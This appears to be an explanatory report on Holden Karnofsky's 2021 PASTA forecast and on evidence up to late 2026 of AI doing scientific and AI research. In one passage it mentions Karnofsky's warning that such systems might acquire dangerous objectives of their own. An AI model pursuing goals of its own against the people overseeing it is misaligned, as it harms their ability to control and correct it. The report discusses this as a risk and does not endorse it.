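# Karnofsky's PASTA forecast (2021) and AI-driven science up to 2026

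## What PASTA means and what Karnofsky forecast in 2021

PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could do all the human work now needed for scientific and technological progress. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in August 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that had spent several years producing technical reports on when very advanced AI might arrive. His posts condensed those reports into a forecast. He estimated the chance of such AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

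PASTA means AI that can take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Whether AI meets this definition depends on what people still have to do themselves, such as reading the literature, designing an experiment or working out how to manufacture the result. Karnofsky meant the term to cover either a single system or a collection of systems. For example, one company's program for writing papers, another's for designing experiments and a third's for dividing up the work would together count as PASTA if they left nothing for a person to do, even though none would count alone.

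Karnofsky wanted a new name partly to avoid the debate over "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. An AI that could do research would qualify as PASTA even if it couldn't run a restaurant, and he thought this narrower ability would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

Karnofsky ultimately wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which he defined as AI strong enough to carry the world into a "qualitatively different future". The Industrial Revolution was the most recent change he cited on that scale. He thought PASTA was a kind of AI that could bring such a change, because it would remove what he saw as the limit on innovation, the number of human minds. Unlike transformative AI, PASTA is defined by its abilities rather than its effect on the world, so a laboratory could in principle build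 it long before the world changed. Much of the argument over his forecast concerns that gap.

### How developers might build it

Karnofsky started with a training method that he called wildly impractical. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and slightly adjusting the connections in its neural network after each win or loss. An AI could similarly learn to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how fast its work was advancing science.

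He expected the real path to be quicker and more piecemeal. Developers could train separate AIs for separate research roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, using examples of good work from people already in those jobs. Once AIs filled enough of the roles, "manager" AIs could learn to oversee them and allocate their work. Other AIs would act as judges. One might learn to find errors in a paper and another to tell whether its ideas were original, and their verdicts would help train an AI to write original, correct papers. In a footnote, he sketched a way to train the judge of originality. One AI would grade old papers using information about how later papers cited them, and its grades would be used to train a second AI that sees only the paper and earlier literature.

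Karnofsky also suggested that an AI might need a huge amount of trial and error to learn general skills, such as how to study a textbook or brainstorm solutions to a problem. After that, it could learn a science about as efficiently as a student does.

Karnofsky thought PASTA could emerge without anyone setting out to build it. He pictured many AI products, each with its own revenue and cycle of improvement, until some set of them could together do everything in research that had needed a human. He also warned that such systems might end up with dangerous objectives of their own. If he was right about the route, PASTA will have no launch date, and people will have to infer its arrival from what researchers no longer need to do.

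### Coverage, feedback loop and speed-up

The post makes several claims that events can check separately.

One is coverage, meaning how many of the human activities in research AI can carry out. The definition requires all of them. If an AI does 95% of a project, a person has to do the rest, and the project moves at that person's pace. Karnofsky used this to explain why the computers of 2021 had not set off an explosion of discovery. They helped with innovation, but it still depended on humans, "whose population is only growing so fast".

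Karnofsky also described a feedback loop in which AI finds better and cheaper ways to make AI. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds, and ideas for improving them would yield more and better systems, which would have more ideas. He thought explosive progress was especially likely if PASTA was at least as good as humans at making more PASTA systems. Matching humans at this would be enough for his argument, which did not require runaway self-improvement, though that might also follow.

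The remaining claim is that science, technology and the economy as a whole would advance much faster. This speed-up is a prediction about what PASTA would cause, whereas coverage is part of its definition. AI could come to do nearly every research task without overall progress getting faster.

A reader raised this possibility in the comments on the series, pointing out that the definition leaves open whether the speed-up must be marginal or orders of magnitude, though in places Karnofsky seemed to assume the latter. Automation could also happen gradually. Scientists of the past might say that computers have already taken over most of their work, given how much calculation, illustration and simulation machines now do, and going from 90% to 99% automated could take years at a familiar rate of growth. The reader had a similar complaint about "transformative AI". The world economy nearly tripled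 during the eighty years of the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. On some readings, then, software has already helped cause a large enough transformation to qualify.

Karnofsky conceded much of this. He agreed that "transformative AI" was vague, and he would not have given the term to superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting well-specified events. He still thought it described something important that he had not seen anyone describe better. On PASTA, he held that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been, but he acknowledged that this was not self-evident and that his series had not tightly proved it. He based this view on the feedback loop, a projection of long-run economic history with the limit on population removed, and the potential of particular technologies.

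The reply only partly answers the worry about gradual automation. It treats the speed-up as a result of enough automation but doesn't specify how much is enough. If AI takes over more and more research while science keeps its old pace, readers can therefore conclude either that Karnofsky was wrong or that AI has not yet automated enough of the research. The reply also leaves open the reader's last question, which was why Karnofsky puts probabilities on the year PASTA arrives if the concept is too loose for a forecast that can be settled.

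### Where the probabilities came from

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky gave a more than 10% chance that something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative AI would appear within 15 years, a looser forecast than the headline figures suggest. He was unsure when something like PASTA would arrive, but thought it more or less inevitable if society and computing kept advancing, since human brains are numerous and seem to need no rare materials.

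Karnofsky based his forecast on measurable quantities underlying AI progress rather than on how impressive AI looked, much as one might track the temperature of water before it bubbles. Computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, and his researcher friends disagreed wildly about which new results mattered. He wrote that it would be "polite" of AI to advance at a steady rate, grade by grade, from passing a fourth-grade science exam to doing Nobel-worthy work, but he did not count on it.

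The method he found most informative was the "biological anchors" model, from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It uses the usual patterns in training costs to estimate the price of training a model the size of a human brain to do the most difficult work that people do. It then estimates when that price would fall far enough that someone would be likely to pay it. The estimate depends on the premise that size and training are what separate existing AI from a human researcher.

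A survey of AI researchers gave similar figures. In 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published the answers of 352 researchers who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky noted that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing. The median date for every task was about 2061, but researchers asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a median of about 2138. They put the automation of AI research, the item nearest to the feedback loop, at about 2104, even though it is one of the tasks machines were supposed to master by 2061. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard, and he called the survey consistent with his numbers but possibly not very informative.

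"Semi-informative priors", another Open Philanthropy report, deliberately ignores almost everything known about AI. It bases its forecast only on how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computation they have put into it, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky used the result mainly to check whether an early arrival should seem outlandish. He thought it should not, because the field was young and investment was rising fast.

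| Basis | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers (published 2017) | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

Karnofsky's own figures are close to those from the survey and the biological anchors, though slightly lower than either for 2100. They are far above the semi-informative priors in every column except the first. He noted in a footnote that all of these methods concern AI at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA itself.

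The forecast has less support than the agreement among these numbers suggests. Karnofsky himself doubted the survey, and the foundation he helped to run produced the other two reports, though outside experts reviewed both. The 2036 figure therefore rests largely on one model of training costs and on his own judgment. He acknowledged that no field of experts studied the question and that no robust consensus supported even the 10%.

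### Scoring a forecast with ten years left

PASTA had not arrived by December 2026, but this counts little against Karnofsky's forecast. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 10% chance over 15 years implies only about a 4% chance by that date. The yearly chance *q* must satisfy (1 − *q*)<sup>15</sup> = 0.9, so *q* is about 0.7%. About 5.3 years passed between August 2021 and December 2026, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>5.3/15</sup>, or about 0.037.

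PASTA's absence so far is therefore only weak evidence against Karnofsky's forecast. A sceptic who gave PASTA no chance would have put the probability of it not arriving in the past five years at 100%, and Karnofsky, on this reckoning, would have put it at 96%. A forecaster who gave PASTA a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 would have put it at about 78%, so its absence counts more against that forecast.

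The 4% figure is probably too high because it assumes a constant yearly chance. Taken at face value, Karnofsky's three figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.7% up to 2036, 2.4% from then until 2060, and 1% for the rest of the century, so he evidently thought PASTA was least likely to arrive in the early years. If the yearly chance began near zero in 2021 and rose steadily until 2036, the total chance by December 2026 would be little more than 1%.

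A harder problem is that "more than 10%" is only a minimum. Forecasters usually grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 11% scores 0.01 if 2036 passes without PASTA and 0.79 if PASTA arrives by then. A forecast of 40% scores 0.16 and 0.36 in the same two cases. Both forecasts fit "more than 10%", so we can't tell which one to grade. No single outcome could refute the minimum either, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen but sometimes do. The figures for 2060 and 2100 are point estimates, but nobody can grade them for decades.

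Elapsed time alone would lower the forecast slightly. Assuming a constant rate, the chance of PASTA arriving in what remains of the 15 years has dropped from 10% to about 6.5%. Only the capabilities AI systems have gained since 2021 could justify raising the forecast.

### What Karnofsky has said since

In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky proposed AI research and development as a measurable stand-in for artificial general intelligence, one easier to track than PASTA as a whole. To learn whether AI can do robotics research, someone would have to organise AIs into teams, give them ample resources and keep testing the results. He knew of nobody doing this for robotics, but AI companies do it every day in their own work.

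Karnofsky described "the world we're in right now" as one where developers, even with great effort and plenty of help, could not get AIs to do research as well as a good human team. He was less confident about what would happen if they could than a reader of the 2021 post might expect. He gave even odds that, if AIs became competitive with human AI researchers, mind for mind, the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much AI progress as several previous years had.

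Karnofsky used a thought experiment in which an AI company clones its few dozen best researchers a million times over but gets no additional chips. This might change little, because the clones would still need computing power to run experiments and train models. Yet AI companies clearly believe that one more top researcher would speed them up, and a company with many more researchers but too few chips would look for improvements that need less computation. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he was sure the clones would accelerate progress but undecided about whether they would cause an explosion. He also thought that AIs able to do only AI research would carry a significant chance of an explosion, so the feedback loop could start well before AI can do every kind of scientific work.

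Karnofsky next wrote about timing on 24 February 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had just revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable AI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky reported that the company's leadership saw a "reasonable probability" of AI crossing two of the policy's high capability thresholds within two years, including AI R&D-5, which concerns AI research. That is much sooner than 2036, though "reasonable probability" is vaguer than "more than 10%", and AI could pass a threshold for AI research without being able to do the rest of science. Other forecasters made much stronger claims that autumn. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that the acceleration had already begun, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,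 expected AI to surpass the best human teams of AI researchers in 2027.

Karnofsky has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on that policy, as the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The most important century* (2025) also records. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, and so has a large financial stake in it. People in his position may overstate what AI can do, but he also described pressure to understate it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the high thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that its systems had not crossed them.

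In 2021 Karnofsky argued against leaving AI forecasts to the people who build AI, which he likened to leaving climate forecasts to solar or oil companies. The same concern now applies to the evidence about his own forecast, because much of it comes from Anthropic, either directly, as in *When AI builds itself*, or through outsiders given access to the company, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

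## How much of scientific research AI systems now carry out

PASTA has to cover all the human work in research, and Karnofsky soon decided that this was the weakest point in his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific progress needs. By December 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. How much of the work they do varies from one stage of a project to the next, and they are not always weakest at the stages people find hardest.

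### Systems from 2023 to 2025

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, paired a language model with an evaluator program. The model wrote short programs, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the model then tried to improve on the best. The system found 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, sixteen more than the previous record. People had chosen the problem and written the evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same loop to much longer programs and found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

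Laboratory work began less smoothly. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that looked up how to carry out two well-known reactions, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and corrected the code when it failed, though a person had to move the plates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new compounds. Most of the products were probably known compounds with their atoms in a disordered arrangement, which the automated analysis had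 mistaken for new, ordered ones. The robots could mix and heat powders adequately, but outside chemists had to find the error in the analysis.

Sakana AI's AI Scientist (2024) did machine learning research, which requires no laboratory. It proposed ideas, coded the experiments and wrote the papers, for about $15 per paper. When Beel and colleagues tested it in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it described established techniques as new. Sakana later submitted three papers by a newer version to a conference workshop, and one passed peer review.

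Two systems from 2025 focused on generating hypotheses. Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, combining relevant evidence that was mostly already in print. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation through years of experiments but had not yet published it. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, a common form of blindness. People ran the experiments on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to test next. Expert reviewers judged about 79% of the statements made by its successor, Kosmos, to be accurate. The rate was about 85% for analyses of data but only 58% for interpretations of the findings.

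### Choosing a question and a line of attack

People still choose most of the questions. The best-known results of 2026 settle problems that mathematicians posed decades or centuries earlier. Sometimes people also supply the strategy. In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on the equations of fluid flow. Their strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been exploring it for several years.

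AI can also arrive at research questions that no one gave it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found a new result about the zeta function while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

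AI systems seem less reliable at recognising which of their results matter. In a paper on matrix multiplication, an OpenAI model proved that any circuit for deciding whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind had been linear. OpenAI's staff released the paper without noticing the result, and two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The human readers therefore showed this weakness as much as the model did.

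Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows in more detail how a person and an AI can share the search for an approach. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If it is true, the best simple estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by little more than the square root of *x*. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes who did what.

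Alpöge set the direction by proposing to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and finding the real setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis, which uses functions that vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would be something like differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, which Alpöge expected would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

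Some results need less guidance. On 6 October OpenAI had released several hundred at once. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) counts 372, while Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) counts 706. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* noted that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had worked with Claude for months (summarised in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

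### Proving and computing

A paper on minimum spanning trees illustrates the proving stage. The problem is to connect a set of points at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each available link, as when a company lays cable between towns. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published a method whose running time is proportional to *m* × α(*m*, *n*), where *m* is the number of links, *n* is the number of points, and α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. A method that makes random choices could already avoid the α factor on average, but nobody knew whether a method without randomness could until *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed that it was possible.

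OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra started from an exact question with a known record to beat. It produced the main ideas, which the three authors called "entirely generated by AI" in a statement that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The authors then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Earlier researchers had also made an essential contribution by deciding that the question was interesting. Removing a factor smaller than 5 will save almost nothing in practice, so no measure of usefulness would have led an AI to the question.

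Two other papers on spanning trees from the same month divided the work differently. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems whose ideas the researchers developed in discussions with GPT-6 Astra. They checked everything themselves, including the references. For *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), Claude and GPT-6 Astra checked and reviewed the results and helped to draft and typeset the text.

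Matrix multiplication shows how far AI has come since AlphaEvolve. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations, and mathematicians want to know how low the exponent can go. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications, applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, gives an exponent of log<sub>4</sub> 48, or about 2.79. Human researchers had already reached about 2.37 by other means, and many thought the lowest possible exponent was 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) wrote his own account of it the same month in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper with an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier,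 2026) discusses that paper.

The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix in a number of steps polynomial in *n*. The permanent is defined much like the determinant but is apparently far harder to compute. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof shows the computation needs at least exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) steps, for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, with exponent 5/4. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but are far below the roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps of the best known method. The proofs are unlikely to be the result of a lucky guess, since two companies' systems settled the same question on the same day.

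It is much harder to say how often AI fails at this stage, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones they tried and abandoned. We therefore can't infer much about the success rate from the number of proofs.

### Running experiments

People do more of the work when research requires physical experiments. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked general-purpose models to design new proteins to bind to five targets. The models reasoned and wrote code, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across the five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of about 19% in 2023, but on different targets, so the figures are not directly comparable.

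An 11% success rate is useful if a laboratory can test many designs cheaply. But someone still has to make and measure the proteins, and a protein that sticks to its target may have no benefit in a living body. Finding that out takes further experiments, which running the design model for longer cannot replace.

A robotic laboratory can take over some of this work. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to make proteins more cheaply, using a mixture of cell extract and chemicals instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results for the next round. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, and the cost of the protein fell 40% below the previous best. People set the goal, prepared and loaded the materials,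 and helped improve the procedures.

Ginkgo and OpenAI's system is essentially FunSearch with robots in place of the evaluator. It worked because each recipe quickly produced a number and the same equipment could test thousands of recipes. They tried it on only one protein, and many biology experiments are slower, less uniform and harder to score. The A-Lab also used robots, and it ran into problems when the measurements needed interpretation.

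### Checking and writing up

Checking has changed most in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Within a day volunteers had done so. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct and set out four checks:

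1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

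Software did nearly all of this, but people have to do the first check. A proof checker can confirm that the code proves a given statement, but only someone who understands number theory can confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

AI can also check arguments that nobody has put into Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

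Explaining a result to people has gone worse. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is now far easier to handle, though still written in code.

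OpenAI's October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, had similar problems. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than those known are out of reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and of earlier work used without explanation. The best help came from another AI, GPT-6 Astra, which was asked what one part of the construction achieved and assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

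A full PASTA would not need to write for people, since other AIs could read its papers. Bad writing by AI systems matters now because people still decide what to research next, and they can't build on a proof they don't understand.

### The 2021 recipe and what developers built

Karnofsky expected developers to train separate AIs for separate research roles. They have mostly trained general models instead, first on huge amounts of text and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test. This approach is closer to Karnofsky's other suggestion, that an AI might learn general skills first and a science afterwards. Developers can then assign different roles to copies of one model by giving them different instructions. In Google's co-scientist, for example, some agents propose hypotheses while others criticise and rank them.

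The judges in the 2021 recipe exist too, but the most reliable one, Lean, is a kind Karnofsky did not describe. It is an ordinary program that required no training, and it checks proofs of any length by the same rules. No comparable program can tell whether an idea is original or important. Karnofsky sketched a judge trained on citations to address that problem, but the AI Scientist's recycled ideas and the overlooked circuit result suggest it is still unsolved.

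Karnofsky had also warned that AI might not advance in the order a human student does. Within mathematics it roughly did, though very fast. Williams traces its progress from a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, through the Navier–Stokes problem in September, to the Riemann hypothesis in November, exactly six months after the first result. Across skills the order was very different from a student's, because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it learned to write a paper that mathematicians could follow.

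People who based their forecasts on how hard the problem was for humans were badly wrong. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting the 2040s, and just before the announcement they predicted about 2035. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, according to Mowshowitz.

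### Checkable and open-ended work

AI advanced first in mathematics and programming because a computer can check whether an answer is right. During training, a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from each result without waiting for a person to grade it. In use, it can try many approaches and keep whichever passes the test. Other researchers can also accept the answer without trusting the system that produced it, as number theorists did with a proof that none of them had read. Laboratory experiments can also test answers, but they are slower and more expensive. For a question such as which disease to study, there may be no agreed way to judge an answer.

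Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of how soon AI will do the rest of research. Williams considers a similar possibility, in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew a more alarming lesson from the Riemann proof, that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of engineering and some of biology, but his claim does not extend to open-ended tasks.

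There is some evidence that AI systems are also improving at open-ended tasks. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in AI research more efficiently than human experts did. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can still widen if models improve faster on the checkable ones.

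The two kinds of task also overlap. Lean can confirm a finished proof but can't assess whether an unfinished idea is promising, and Claude had to suggest a chain of length √*X* before there was a finished proof to check. Choosing which idea to pursue takes something like a researcher's judgement. In mathematics, a model can practise that judgement on thousands of problems that eventually get a definite answer. A biologist choosing between two explanations of a disease may wait years to learn which is right, and a model trained on such choices would have to wait too.

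## Whether AI is speeding up the research that improves AI

Karnofsky's condition for the feedback loop was an AI as good as people at making better AI, and no AI had met it by December 2026. But the loop can start earlier, because a model that does only part of the research can still help researchers finish the next model sooner.

The loop begins with an idea for a better algorithm or design, which someone codes and tests in experiments. If it works, it becomes a compute multiplier, an improvement that gives the same capability for less training compute (the computation used to train a model for use). The company builds its new multipliers into a stronger model, which helps with the next ideas. AI can take over coming up with ideas and writing code, but the company still has to buy the computation that experiments need, called experiment compute. Much of the argument about the loop in late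 2026 was about how much this need matters.

### Writing the code

In the best early experiment, METR recruited experienced open-source developers in 2025 and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR could not simply repeat the trial in 2026 because, according to METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), developers had become too attached to AI for a randomised trial to work.

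Survey answers suggest a large change, but they are a poor substitute for measurement. In May, METR (2026) reported that engineers and researchers estimated AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. A year earlier, developers' answers to a similar question had been wrong by 40 percentage points.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly written by Claude, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa used the figure to estimate uplift, meaning how many times faster a person works with AI than without it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else, then an eightfold rise in code alone raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

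This estimate hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers spend fewer hours coding and more on other work, so AI must have made each coding hour far more productive to explain the eightfold rise. The estimate depends more on whether AI writes longer code for the same job, as it seems to have done in the 2025 trial. Kwa's figure falls to about 2 after a rough correction for length and an allowance for AI helping less with the most important code. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

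### Choosing experiments

METR's main measure of what models can do by themselves is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

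METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

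Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to test whether a model can pick promising experiments, which a long time horizon doesn't show. The AI chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so a model can't do better just by writing better code. On eight open-ended tasks in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and each doubling is in effect a doubling of the chips available for experiments.

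Models did worse when METR specified less of the problem. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation requires a model to decide what is worth measuring, whereas a TasteVal task gives it a research problem to start from.

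In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. "Intern" isn't a measurable standard. If it means an assistant that can carry out well-specified parts of a project someone else supplies, OpenAI probably met the target, since by November public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

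### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the whole loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

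METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

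When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrates Anthropic's older models, which would make the later climb look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

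Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because METR had to leave out most of the evidence behind it. The evidence it did include is about well-specified tasks, which are also where AI has advanced fastest in other fields.

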